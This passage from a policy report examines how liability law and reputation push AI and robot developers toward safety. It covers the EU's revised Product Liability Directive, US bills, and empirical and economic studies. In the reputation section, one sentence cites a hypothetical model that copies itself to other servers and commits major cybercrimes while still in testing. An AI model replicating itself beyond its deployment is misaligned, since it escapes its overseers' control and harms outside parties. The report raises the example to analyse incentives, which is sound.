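The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, which replaces a 1985 product liability directive, goes much further. It treats software as a product, whether it runs on a robot or in the cloud, and a company that provides an AI system as its manufacturer. The directive exempts free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially, but a firm that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects. Only individuals can claim compensation, which covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not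 used purely for work, and loss of private data. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses are not grounds for a claim by themselves.

The victim has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect, and courts must take into account any ability it has to keep learning after sale. The European Union explains in the directive's recitals, which guide courts but do not bind them, that a company that designs a product capable of unexpected behavior should still have to pay when that behavior hurts someone. This nearly reverses Matthias's argument that unpredictability excuses the manufacturer, because here it is part of the reason to make the manufacturer pay.

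Manufacturers can usually avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. The robot company would have a strong defence on this ground, because its robot learned the shortcut in week nine. But the directive removes the defence for defects in software within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer keeps control as long as it can send updates. Giving up updates probably wouldn't restore the defence, since the recitals also treat software that the company supplied as within its control.

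If continuous learning changes a product substantially, the law treats the product as entering the market on the day of the change. Unless a more specific safety rule applies, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and makes the product more dangerous or dangerous in a new way. A newly learned shortcut across a car park exit might qualify. *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, a law firm commentary published on Mondaq, notes that a substantial modification could bring a product sold before December 2026 under the new rules.

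The law also makes the family's case easier to prove. Once their claim is plausible, the court can order the company to hand over evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. If the case is still too complex for them to prove, they only have to show that a defect was likely or that it was a likely cause of the injury, and they don't have to explain how the neural network works. The court also presumes a defect if the robot lacks logging equipment that safety law requires, which makes it riskier for a developer to keep no records, but only where another law requires them. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

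If a faulty navigation model from another firm caused the accident, the family can claim the full amount from either firm. The two firms can then dispute how much each should pay.

### The development-risk defence

A company still does not have to pay for harm if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The recitals refer to the most advanced knowledge accessible, whatever the company itself knew, so a developer that never tested its robots gains nothing from its own ignorance. The directive also makes no exception for defects that would have been expensive to discover. If a costly test would have revealed the shortcut, the company seems to be liable even if a reasonable company would not have run the test, which makes the directive stricter than negligence in this respect.

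How much the defence would help the robot company depends on what counts as the defect. Eversheds Sutherland's guide *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) says that the test is specific to the product and the defect. Probably nobody could have discovered before the sale that the robot would tend to cut across this particular exit, but every engineer in the company could have discovered a broader defect, that it could adopt any new route without a check. American courts face a similar choice when they decide how broadly to describe a foreseeable harm. The recital about unexpected behaviour favours the broad description, and I think most people's expectations of a machine that drives past children do too.

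The defence also depends on timing, because it refers to what people could have discovered either when the product went on the market or while the manufacturer controlled it. A company would prefer the first date. One recital mentions only the period of control, which for this robot includes the three weeks in which its logs would have shown the shortcut, but another recital repeats both alternatives. No court has settled the point because the directive is so new.

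The defence looks stronger in the blocked-flue case. But the company would have to prove that nobody could have discovered the danger, and the family's lawyer might cite Matthias's 2004 article, in which a robot dog learns to do something dangerous because it saves battery power.

EU member states can make companies pay even for undiscoverable defects by removing the defence that covers them. A state that already does so may continue if it notifies the European Commission by 9 December 2026. A state that wants a new exception to the defence must limit it to specific categories of product, show that it is proportionate and serves the public interest, and wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion. A state could therefore remove the defence for delivery robots, for example, but not for all products at once. Hungary has limited the defence for pharmaceuticals, according to Eversheds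 Sutherland.

### Which countries have adopted the directive

A directive generally gives people no claim against a private company until their country has written it into national law. The deadline for the new EU Product Liability Directive was 9 December 2026, and many countries were late. In the autumn, Eversheds Sutherland counted only Hungary and Croatia as finished. Twelve others had started, and thirteen, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. Germany published its law on 27 October, as A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports. Ireland's government said it would meet the deadline but had published no draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A child hurt by a robot in Dublin may therefore have a weaker claim, for a while, than one hurt by the same model in Berlin.

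States may be stricter or more lenient than the directive only where it allows, but their laws already differ. Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the rule that helps victims who face excessive difficulties in proving their case. German courts can also order third parties, such as suppliers and software providers, to disclose evidence. At a parliamentary hearing in April, summarised in the Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026), the law professor Gerhard Wagner had doubted whether a national legislature was allowed to add this power. The power could matter for learning systems, because the firm that trained the navigation model may hold the most useful records.

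The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* describes it as a set of common rules on evidence and the burden of proof for people who claim that someone's fault led an AI system to harm them. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The withdrawal is a loss for people whom product liability does not help, such as a job applicant unfairly rejected by a careless employer's software. But the proposal concerned claims based on fault, so it would have done little about harm that was nobody's fault.

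### The delivery robot in both systems

Suppose the company sells the same robots in Denver and Berlin in 2027. The table gives the likely results, assuming it has the money to pay.

| What happened | Denver | Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| The company skipped a sensible check on new routes, and a robot hit a child | Pays | Pays |
| Staff checked new routes carefully but missed the dangerous one | Probably doesn't pay | Probably pays |
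| A robot blocked a flue and poisoned a family | Probably doesn't pay | Pays unless it proves that nobody could have discovered the danger |
| A robot drove as safely as anyone could expect, and a child ran into it | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay |
| A robot blocked a street and a shop lost a day's trade | Probably doesn't pay | Doesn't pay under the directive |

The second row matters most for the incentive claim. In Denver, the company has met the standard of reasonable care, so the law gives it no reason to look for the routes that its staff miss, whereas in Berlin it saves money by finding them. The fourth row shows that the European rule is not fully strict either, because a manufacturer, unlike a tiger's keeper, pays only if its product was less safe than people are entitled to expect. The company therefore doesn't bear the whole residual loss and may still put too many robots on the street.

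### Should developers pay without fault?

American law professors disagree about whether courts and legislators should make developers pay more often. Weil wants strict liability for the most advanced systems, with punitive damages for accidents that reveal a risk of catastrophe. Liability in Denver would then extend well beyond liability in Berlin, because the developer of such a system would pay whether or not it was defective.

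Choi prefers negligence because it focuses on the people who design, test and maintain AI systems. If the law focuses only on the product, he thinks, engineers can dissociate themselves from the harm. He also doubts the common argument that strict liability makes whoever knows most about a danger use that knowledge. If developers do not know how to prevent harm at a reasonable cost, he argues, strict liability merely penalises them. But a company that expects to pay for harm also has a reason to acquire that knowledge, or to release fewer systems until it has. Choi accepts something close to this last point when he says that critics who think AI isn't ready for the public should prefer strict liability.

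Choi's standard may require too little care. He suggests judging AI developers as courts judge doctors, by the customs of their profession, because experts do not yet agree on the best methods. Developers would have to explain the custom in court and could not defend obviously bad practices. But a developer that followed a lax custom would avoid liability, and earlier work by Boyd and Ingberman suggests that judging by custom produces too little safety. Engineers usually would not pay either, because employers are liable for their employees' negligence. Choi also imagines making AI developers professionals with their own duties and insurance, which would shift some of the cost toward the person who decides how long to test.

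Ramakrishnan offers a qualified defence of negligence on different grounds. One is that developers do not capture all the benefits of the systems they release, since users may gain far more than they pay and other people may gain without paying at all. Strict liability makes a developer bear all the harm while it receives only part of the benefit, so it may deter developers from releasing systems that are worth having.

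Suppose, with invented figures, that a medical model would earn its developer $10m and bring everyone else $30m in benefits, but would cause $15m of expected harm even with due care. Releasing it would make society $25m better off. The developer would release it under negligence and earn $10m, but would keep it back under strict liability because it would lose $5m. Now suppose another model would also earn $10m and cause $15m of expected harm, but would bring everyone else only $2m in benefits. Under negligence, the developer would still release it, making society $3m worse off.

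If the developer's profit is P, the benefit to others is E and the remaining harm is H, a release is worthwhile when P + E is greater than H. Under strict liability, the developer gains from a release only when P is greater than H, so a worthwhile release may be deterred when E is large. Under negligence, the developer gains whenever P is positive, even if H is large enough to make the release harmful overall. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases cheaply and cause only ordinary accidents has good reason to agree with Ramakrishnan. Weil thinks most of the expected harm lies in catastrophes, which makes H much larger, so the two may disagree about the facts at least as much as about the law.

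The fact that developers don't capture all the benefits of their models is also not a very good reason to let them injure people without paying. A government could instead subsidise the medical model and keep strict liability, so that people harmed by the model would be compensated. But someone would have to work out which models deserve a subsidy and how large it should be. A negligence rule avoids that task, but it gives the same advantage to models that bring other people almost no benefit.

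Ramakrishnan would also bring negligence law closer to the European directive. When a model clearly fails to perform as safely as people may legitimately expect, or does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, he would let the victim take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. This rule might help the child's family, although the jury could still decide that the company had been careful. He would also let people recover for some financial and emotional injuries that negligence law now excludes.

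He does not think any of this is enough. The threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new dangers, and society relies on those developers to find them. He concludes that outside experts or officials need to check their work before anyone gets hurt.

US senators have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley's AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers under federal law for defective designs. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from many lawsuits over errors their systems make when professionals such as doctors use them, if the developers publish certain information about the systems. Neither bill passed that year. In Britain, the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, proposed on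 8 October 2026 that software and AI systems should count as products under strict product liability. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the consultation runs until 14 January 2027 and that the final report should follow late that year.

The RISE Act would come close to making only the doctor liable, and in De Chiara and colleagues' model, the developer invests nothing in reliability under that rule. The bill's disclosure requirement might help, but only if the published information lets doctors tell a reliable system from an unreliable one.

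## Do firms that face more liability take more care in practice?

The difference between the laws in Denver and Berlin matters for safety only if companies respond to the threat of damages. Firms in the economic models always respond, because they buy any precaution that costs less than it saves them in expected damages. Real managers may not know the law, may rely on an insurer to pay the damages, or may already be as careful as they know how to be. Economists can test the models by finding places where the law changed for some people but not for others, and comparing what the two groups did next. Much of this work is about cars, factories and hospitals, where the dangers are familiar.

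### Drivers who became harder to sue

By 1975, sixteen American states had adopted no-fault motor insurance laws. Under these laws, a driver's own insurer pays for her injuries no matter who caused the crash, and she can sue the other driver only if her losses or injuries pass a threshold. Careless drivers therefore pay for less of the harm they cause. A public compensation fund for people hurt by robots would affect incentives in much the same way.

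Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, used records from every state between 1970 and 1998 to test whether no-fault laws, which limit victims' right to sue, led to more road deaths. Most no-fault states made insurance compulsory at the same time, and insurance may itself make drivers less careful, so they compared no-fault states with states that required insurance but still let victims sue. They also controlled for national trends, lasting differences between states, and factors such as income and unemployment.

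They estimate that no-fault laws raised road deaths by about 6%. For scale, 6% of all American road deaths in those years would be 2,400 to 3,200 a year. Deaths also rose more where the threshold for suing was higher.

The estimate is open to doubt. When Cohen and Dehejia looked only at the four years around each law's passage, the effect was smaller and could have been due to chance, though they also had far fewer observations. Other studies disagree with one another. Elisabeth Landes found in 1982 that no-fault laws increased deaths, but Paul Zador and Adrian Lund repeated her analysis with more years of data and found the opposite. The U.S. Department of Transportation (1984) compared the sixteen no-fault states with the other thirty-four and found no evidence of an effect. *The Incentive Effects of No Fault Automobile Insurance*, by David Cummins, Richard Phillips and Mary Weiss, found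 higher rates of fatal accidents under no-fault from 1982 to 1994. According to Cohen and Dehejia, the earlier studies did not try to separate the effect of the no-fault rule from that of the compulsory insurance that came with it, which may explain some of the disagreement.

Cohen and Dehejia also tried to measure the effect of insurance by itself. They estimate that traffic deaths rise by 2% for each percentage point drop in the share of uninsured drivers, because people who buy insurance have less to lose from a crash. This estimate is less reliable because it relies on compulsory insurance laws, which had no clear effect on deaths when Cohen and Dehejia looked at them directly. They suggest that newly insured drivers took less care while drivers who stayed uninsured, now illegally, took more, so the two effects partly cancelled out.

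A driver has a stronger reason to be careful than a robot company does, because she may die in the crash. If the threat of a lawsuit still affects how she drives, it could matter more to a company whose managers are far from where its robots operate. But it could also matter less, because the company's shareholders pay for decisions that its product manager makes, while the driver pays for her own.

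### Factories whose owners stopped being liable

*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) studies companies subject to Superfund, a 1980 American law that makes those responsible for a toxic site pay to clean it up. The average cleanup costs $43 million. A subsidiary that owns a polluting plant often cannot pay that much, which raises the question of whether its parent company has to.

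Until 1998, whether a parent company had to pay for cleaning up pollution from a subsidiary's plant depended on where the plant was. In about half the country, federal courts made the parent pay if it controlled the subsidiary or, in some regions, if it could have controlled it. Elsewhere, the parent usually didn't have to pay unless it had abused the corporate form, for example to commit fraud. The Supreme Court then ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent that had not abused the corporate form had to pay only if it had operated the plant itself. The ruling removed a threat of liability for parents in the stricter regions and changed little for the rest.

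Akey and Appel compared plants in the two sets of regions between 1994 and 2003, including plants that belonged to the same parent company. In the five years after the ruling, plants in the formerly strict regions released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than they would have if they had followed the same trend as the other plants. They also made 15% to 17% fewer changes to their production processes that reduce pollution, such as modifying equipment. Akey and Appel found no measurable change in the plants' output or employment. In the terms of the accident models, the plants took less care without measurably changing their level of activity.

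The increase was concentrated in the subsidiaries least able to pay their debts, as the theory of judgment-proof firms predicts. A parent's liability matters only when its subsidiary runs out of money. Investors also seem to have expected the ruling to benefit parents, since the shares of the parents most exposed to it rose about 1% around the time of the oral arguments.

One weakness of the study is that plants report their own emissions, although the Environmental Protection Agency fines them for false reports and an audit found the figures accurate to within 3% in most industries. A more serious limitation for this report is that plant managers know what goes into the ground. The study shows that companies do less about a known harm when they expect to pay less for it, but it cannot show whether they also stop looking for harms they don't know about.

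The rise in pollution came from parent companies whose executive pay rewarded risk, which supports the earlier worry about the product manager whose bonus depends on this year's deliveries. Akey and Appel also cite an argument by Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins that the prospect of very large liabilities leads firms to move their dangerous work into separate companies. A robot company facing strict liability could do the same by putting each city's fleet into a subsidiary that owns little except the robots, which would change how the company was organised without making anyone safer.

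Akey and Appel study who pays when a subsidiary cannot. On strict liability, they cite Anna Alberini and David Austin, who found fewer environmental accidents where polluters had to pay regardless of fault. They also cite Roy Shapira and Luigi Zingales, who argue that firms can know full well that they are liable for pollution and still cause the harm.

### Doctors who faced a different standard

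Malpractice law is the branch of negligence law that applies to doctors. Courts in some American states have compared a doctor with other doctors in the same area, while courts in others have used doctors nationally. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, used hospital records to study what happened when states changed this standard. NBER's *Medical Malpractice Laws and Health Care Quality* (2014), a summary of an earlier version of their paper, reports that hospitals tended to score better on quality after their state moved from local custom to a national standard.

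This gives some support to the worry that Choi's standard, professional custom, would require too little care from AI developers.

Frakes and Jena found no matching decline in quality when the law became more lenient, either after states adopted standards that arguably tolerated worse care or after they capped damages for losses such as pain, which have no market price. Perhaps doctors who have learned a better way to treat patients keep using it even when a court would excuse them for stopping. That would count against the premise that people take precautions only to protect themselves. But hospital records may also miss small lapses, or doctors may have paid little attention to the caps.

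AI developers may be less likely than doctors to keep taking care if the law excuses them from liability. Their professional bodies have less power over them than doctors' do, as Goetze points out, and a software engineer never meets most of the people her work might hurt.

Damage caps seem to have affected the companies that sell to doctors. In *Punishing Robots*, a review of the evidence on liability and innovation, Galasso and Luo (2019) include two of their own studies. In one, covering 1985 to 2005, a state's cap on damages was associated with a 15% fall in medical device patents. The fall was largest in the fields where patients are most likely to sue. Their explanation is that doctors who worry less about lawsuits buy fewer monitors, diagnostic tools and other devices that help them avoid mistakes, so companies invent fewer of them.

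Capping damages discouraged safety devices but did no visible harm to patients. Both findings can be true because new devices take time to reach patients, so a drop in invention would not show up in hospital records right away. Some of the missing devices also may not have been very good, though the caps did not seem to affect either the most or the least valuable patents. Researchers who measure care only in the first few years after a change in the law could miss this effect.

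The device study also qualifies De Chiara and colleagues' result that a developer invests nothing in reliability if only the doctor is liable. Unlike the doctor in their model, doctors who buy medical devices can apparently judge safety well enough to pay for it, so their liability affects the manufacturer through its sales.

### Does liability stop useful products?

Many people worry more that liability will deter companies from making useful things. The business scholar Michael Porter wrote in 1990 that American product liability was extreme and uncertain enough to hold back innovation. The best evidence for this worry in Galasso and Luo's review is their second study, of medical implants.

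In the 1980s, Vitek was a leading maker of jaw implants. The American regulator had approved the implants and surgeons thought them safe. Late in the decade, many patients developed unexpected problems, and their lawsuits bankrupted Vitek in 1990. The patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a raw material for the implants and had plenty of money. DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars from those sales. It won every case, but doing so took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

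Alarmed, many other suppliers stopped selling materials to companies that made permanent implants. Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants, excluding the kinds involved in the lawsuits, with patents for medical devices whose suppliers had no reason to fear being sued. Before 1990, the two had been rising in parallel. Over the next five years, implant patents fell substantially behind, and the gap widened with time. The main reason appears to be that implant makers expected to run short of materials. In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing, making, testing or distributing the implants.

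DuPont would have spent its $40 million however careful it had been. A company can avoid a cost like that only by leaving the business, so the cost gives it no reason to take more care. Under a well-run strict liability rule, by contrast, a company pays less in damages if it causes less harm. So the implant case is mainly evidence against making peripheral suppliers defend themselves for years, and weaker evidence on whether the manufacturer should pay.

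A small firm that sells map data to the robot company for a few thousand dollars is in much the same position as DuPont was, and might sensibly stop selling the data. The robot company would lose far more by giving up its robots. The developer of a general-purpose model is in between, because it may earn very little from any one risky use but a great deal from all of them together.

Patents also measure inventions, not benefits to patients. Some of the implants that nobody developed might have helped people, and others might have failed as Vitek's did.

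Another argument that liability stifles innovation is that industries that escaped it have succeeded. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, cites the COVID vaccine, SpaceX's rocket launches, mobile phone towers and social media, which all had some kind of legal protection. It also cites software, which companies sell under contracts that disclaim nearly all liability. The pattern is suggestive, but legislators tend to protect technologies they already expect to be valuable, so these might have succeeded with less protection. The list also leaves out whatever harm the protection allowed.

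Galasso and Luo also report an older study by Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore, which compares the research spending of large American manufacturers in many industries between 1980 and 1984 with their expected product liability insurance costs. Where these costs were low or moderate, firms with higher costs spent more on research, but where they were very high, the relationship reversed. The pattern came mainly from research on products rather than manufacturing methods, which Viscusi and Moore took as a sign that firms were designing safer products.

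That is a correlation over five years, and other differences between industries could account for some of it. Research spending is also a loose measure of care, because it can include money spent on making a product faster.

### How liability can do both

Galasso and Luo use a simple model to show how liability can encourage some inventions and discourage others. A product earns b before liability and has a chance r of injuring someone. An injury costs the firm H, which includes legal fees and lost reputation as well as damages. The firm's expected profit is therefore b − rH.

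The firm already sells an old product, O, and can try to develop a new one, N. It chooses x, the chance that the research will succeed, and pays x²/2 for it. The cost rises faster and faster because each further improvement in the odds is harder to achieve. If the research fails, the firm keeps selling the old product. The firm does best by choosing

x = (b_N − b_O) + (r_O − r_N)H.

The first bracket is the extra money the new product would earn. The second, which is multiplied by H, is how much safer the new product is than the old one. Raising H therefore increases research on safer products and reduces research on more dangerous ones.

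Suppose, with invented figures, that the robot company's current model earns 0.4 and has a 0.2 chance of injuring someone. The company could develop a safer robot that earns the same and halves the risk to 0.1, a faster robot that earns 0.6 with a risk of 0.3, or a robot for a new and very profitable market that earns 0.9, also with a risk of 0.3. The table shows how hard the company would try to develop each robot, considered separately.

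| Cost of an injury to the firm (H) | Chance of developing the safer robot | Chance of developing the faster robot | Chance of developing the very profitable robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20% | 50% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| 2 | 20% | 0% | 30% |

Without liability, the company has no reason to work on the safer robot. When an injury costs it 2, it drops the faster robot and puts the same effort into the safer one. A count of new robots of these two kinds would miss this change, because liability replaces one with the other. The company still develops the very profitable robot in every row, though with less effort under liability. Liability is most likely to stop products that are only a little better than what the firm already sells. An AI developer that expects enormous profits from its next model would probably not abandon it because of ordinary damages.

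The formula assumes that the company always keeps its old robot on sale. Suppose the company can instead withdraw that robot. When an injury costs 3, the old robot loses money, so the company would rather sell nothing. Developing the safer robot would then gain the company only 0.1, so it puts in enough effort for a 10% chance of success, down from 20%. When an injury costs 4, even the safer robot would earn nothing, so the company stops research altogether. As liability increases, safety research therefore rises and then falls, which is the pattern Viscusi and Moore found.

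Less research is not always a loss, since the faster robot might have done more harm than its extra deliveries were worth. The concern that liability stifles innovation is strongest when a developer captures only a small part of its product's benefit, as with the medical model, or when liability is so high or arbitrary that firms leave the market no matter what they do.

### How far the evidence carries over to AI

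The drivers and the chemical companies knew what harm they might cause and what precautions they could take. For dangers like these, the evidence gives fairly good reason to think that AI developers who expect to pay less for harm will take somewhat less care. A robot company already knows that its machines run into people, so it should respond to liability for collisions much as a chemical company responds to liability for waste.

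The size of the response is harder to apply to AI developers. No-fault laws removed only some lawsuits between drivers, and the *Bestfoods* ruling mattered only when a subsidiary could not pay. The drivers and companies studied also remained subject to other rules, such as traffic law and the regulation of working waste sites. Figures like 6% therefore measure the effect of weakening one of several pressures. A developer that faced neither liability nor regulation might cut its precautions by much more.

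There is little evidence on whether liability leads firms to look for unknown dangers. Vitek's is the only case here in which the harm surprised a whole industry. Liability did not lead anyone to discover the fault in time, and afterwards suppliers left and invention slowed. But the study tracked patents, which would not show whether surviving manufacturers began to test their implants for longer or follow up their patients. It therefore does not rule out that liability sometimes leads firms to search for hidden dangers.

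Lawsuits may also take too long to influence AI developers much. DuPont's cases lasted ten years, and a developer may replace a model several times before a lawsuit over the first version ends. Developers might still respond early to a liability they expect, as investors did when they bought shares before the Supreme Court had ruled, but the threat is weaker if the liability would arrive several products later. For very rare disasters, *Hyperdimensional* asserts that liability gives companies only a weak incentive because managers tend not to think about such extreme losses. This is plausible, and it would mean that firms take even less care than economic models predict. Those models already predict too little care from a firm that a disaster would bankrupt.

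Evidence about people who use machines can't replace evidence about the companies that build them. Galasso and Luo cite a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, which American investigators attributed partly to a driver who paid too little attention and relied too heavily on the car's automation, despite the manufacturer's warnings. He had strong reasons to take care. The crash is a reason to worry about users who hand control to a machine, but it doesn't show how much Tesla would have spent on safety under a different liability rule. Kim and Hinds's experiment on how people blame a delivery robot has the same limitation, because it measured the opinions of onlookers, which a developer might react to or ignore.

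None of these studies separates liability from blame, either. A careless driver under a no-fault law is less likely to be sued, and so less likely to have a court find her careless. If she then drives less carefully, the reason could be the lower risk of paying damages or the lower risk of being blamed. The incentive claim is about what happens when blame disappears, so a proper test would compare developers who face the same damages but different amounts of blame.

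Researchers could more easily test liability directly, by comparing what similar AI developers spend on testing and monitoring under different liability rules. The European Union's new directive offers one opportunity, because member states are adopting it at different times, much as American states adopted no-fault insurance. But the comparison would work best for products that companies build or adjust for each country, such as delivery robots. A developer that sells the same chatbot in Berlin and Dublin will probably test it once and take as much care as the stricter country's rules make worthwhile.

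## Does fear for reputation make AI developers take care?

A customer can stop buying from a company without proving that anyone there was negligent or could have foreseen the harm. A developer can therefore lose sales over a harm that was nobody's fault, even where no court would make it pay. Whether it does depends on who got hurt and what customers know about it.

### When customers punish carelessness

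Suppose a fault in a delivery robot crushes groceries, which costs each grocer $300 a year in refunds. The robot company could fix the fault for $200 per robot per year. A grocer would pay up to $300 a year more for a robot without the fault, so the company gains by fixing it even if nobody decides who was to blame for the damage.

Fear for reputation makes the robot's developer take care only if the grocer bears the loss. If shoppers keep coming back despite broken eggs, the grocer has no reason to pay for a better robot. The grocer also has to notice the damage and trace it to the robot rather than to a careless packer. Finally, the grocer needs an alternative, such as a rival's robot or a van, because a company can ignore complaints from customers who have nowhere else to go.

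AI developers' customers meet these conditions to varying degrees. Trout thinks people can judge the everyday reliability of chatbots fairly well, because public benchmarks measure how often each one makes things up and reviewers report the faulty code it writes. A business that builds a model into its operations may find the consequences much harder to foresee. Some harms are also slow and private, as when a chatbot gradually reinforces a user's delusions.

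In the theoretical work that Trout reviews, firms tend to take less care when customers are less able to observe a product's safety. A firm's reputation can make up part of the shortfall, but less so as competition increases. One possible reason is that competition lowers profits, so a firm has less to lose when customers leave.

Customers also react to what they hear, which may not be what happened. A company that fears for its reputation can fix a fault or hide it, and hiding it is sometimes cheaper.

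### Customers and strangers

The check on newly learned routes is just as worthwhile as fixing the grocery fault, but it protects pedestrians rather than saving grocers money. A grocer therefore has no financial reason to pay more for a robot that has the check.

Trout calls accidents that hurt customers *product accidents* and accidents that hurt anyone else *non-product accidents*. For product accidents, market pressure can partly replace liability. A developer that stopped its chatbot from making things up would win a great deal of business, so competition already gives developers a reason to fund research on that problem. Liability matters more for non-product accidents because the victims are not customers who can switch to a competitor. One of Trout's examples is a model that copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes while it is still in testing and has no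 customers.

Some shoppers might avoid a grocer whose robot had injured a child, and the grocer would then bear part of the cost. Customers can also learn something about the product from an injury to a stranger, since a robot that misjudges a car park exit may also misjudge a kerb and tip out their shopping. But the penalty then depends on what customers conclude about their own risk, and may have little to do with how badly the stranger was hurt.

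Reputation gives developers even less reason to prevent rare disasters. Trout argues that preventing them gives a developer no reliable advantage over its rivals, because customers may go for years without seeing any difference. Many AI start-ups also have a more urgent reason to worry about bankruptcy than about reputation. In a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric that Trout describes, a firm's care depends on what is most likely to bankrupt it. If that is an accident, the firm may take more care than is worthwhile. If it is poor profits, the firm takes too little, because spending money on safety makes bankruptcy more likely. A start-up that must grow quickly to keep its investors is probably more at risk from poor profits.

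Trout argues that developers neglect these disasters, citing news reports of rushed safety tests and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research given higher priority. This evidence is suggestive, but experts' opinions about priorities don't measure what companies spend on safety.

### A reputation that firms share

One developer's disaster might turn people against all AI companies. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a disaster at any one of five developers would cost each of them $10 billion in lost profits, and that one firm could spend $300 million on a precaution that cuts its chance of a disaster by one percentage point. The precaution would save the industry $500 million in expected losses, but the firm itself would save only $100 million. So the firm skips the precaution, and the other four do the same. The precaution would be worth even more if the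 victims' losses were counted too.

The problem is smaller if customers can tell the firms apart, because they might then move from the careless firm to a careful one. The careful firm would lose nothing and might gain. Shared reputation therefore weakens care most where the public thinks of "AI" rather than of particular companies.

Trout compares AI developers with the owners of nuclear power stations. After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the public and regulators turned against the whole American industry. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. The American owners realised after Three Mile Island that they were "hostages of each other" and set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, collects good practices and gives operators report cards. It relies mostly on peer pressure,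 but it once forced out a plant owner's chief executive by leaking damaging information to the federal regulator. Trout regards this as unusually effective self-regulation, though it depends on the threat of government action.

This shared interest also led the owners to keep information from the public. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the plant's manufacturer, damaging facts about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle, and they did.

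The plant owners had shared a reputation for years before 1979, but they organised to protect it only after the accident. The leading AI developers already have a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, but Trout thinks it is still very far from resembling the nuclear institute.

Good intentions would not fully solve the problem either. Suppose ten developers would release a dangerous system only by honest mistake, and each has an independent 5% chance of making that mistake. The chance that at least one releases one is about 40%. Philosophers call this the *unilateralist's curse*, and it gets worse as the number of developers grows.

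### A provider and its clients

Many people use an AI model through another business that pays for access to it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market with one provider of a language model and several competing client firms. In one example, the clients are travel agencies whose chatbots may give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. If that happens, the agency damages its reputation or pays a penalty, but the provider does not.

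The provider moves first and chooses how much safety training to give the model. Each agency then negotiates a fee with the provider, decides how much further safety training to add, and competes for customers. If the provider trains on n examples and an agency adds k of its own, accidents cost the agency

b/(k + n^ρ)^β

for each sale. Here b is how costly it is to have too little safety data, and β is how quickly more data reduces that cost. The exponent ρ is less than 1, because the provider's general examples are less useful to a travel agency than its own. The agency chooses k to minimise

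Ab/(k + n^ρ)^β + λk,

where λ is the price of an example and A is the profit the agency loses when its cost per sale rises by one unit. If it adds any data at all, it stops when its total level of safety, k + n^ρ, reaches (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

Competition pushes the agencies to invest because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. Suppose four agencies sell fairly similar holidays. With a middling value for similarity in Tsoy's formulas, a cut in accident costs that raises one agency's profit by $2m lowers its rivals' profits by $1m in total. If the safety data needed for that cut costs $1.5m, the agency gains $0.5m by buying it, but the four agencies together lose $0.5m. Tsoy concludes that clients such as these agencies generally invest more in safety than is best for the industry's profits.

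Customers also gain when lower costs make holidays cheaper. If we count that gain, the four agencies in this example invest slightly too little. They would invest too much only if their holidays were more alike or there were more agencies. This comparison still leaves out any harm to customers that the agencies don't pay for.

More competition can also reduce safety. With eight agencies instead of four, each has fewer customers and so gains less from preventing accidents. If β is 1 and the provider does little training, each agency's safety level falls by about 18%.

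The provider has a reason to invest in safety even though accidents cost it nothing, because agencies will pay more for a safer model. But it gets only part of the benefit. Suppose $3m of safety training would be worth $1m to each of the four agencies. If the provider and the agencies bargain as equals, its fees rise by half the total benefit, or $2m, so it doesn't do the training. The agencies would gain if they jointly paid the provider to do it, but each negotiates alone, after the provider has decided whether to do the training.

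When the provider invests more, the agencies respond by investing less. As long as they still add some data of their own, the chatbots' overall safety stays the same, and the provider's extra training only saves the agencies money. Customers benefit from that training only once it exceeds the level the agencies would have chosen for themselves.

Tsoy also considers making the provider liable. If legislators only move part of the agencies' accident costs to the provider, it raises its fees to match, and nobody's investment or profit changes. If they add new liability on top of the old, accidents become more expensive, which is a reason to prevent them, but the service also becomes less profitable, which leaves less to gain from improving it. Investment rises if safety training can prevent most of the harm covered by the new liability.

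Liability matters much more in De Chiara and colleagues' model than in Tsoy's, mainly because the doctor in their model cannot see what the developer spent on reliability, while Tsoy's agencies know how much training the provider did before they agree on a fee. Real clients are somewhere in between. If Trout is right that businesses struggle to evaluate the models they buy, Tsoy's model overstates the provider's incentive to invest, and moving liability to the provider may matter more than the model suggests.

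Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become steadily rarer as developers add safety data. In the model, firms take harm to outsiders into account only if someone makes them pay for it. The model therefore gives some reason to expect developers to take care over product accidents, but it is a poor guide to what they will do about a system that attacks outsiders.

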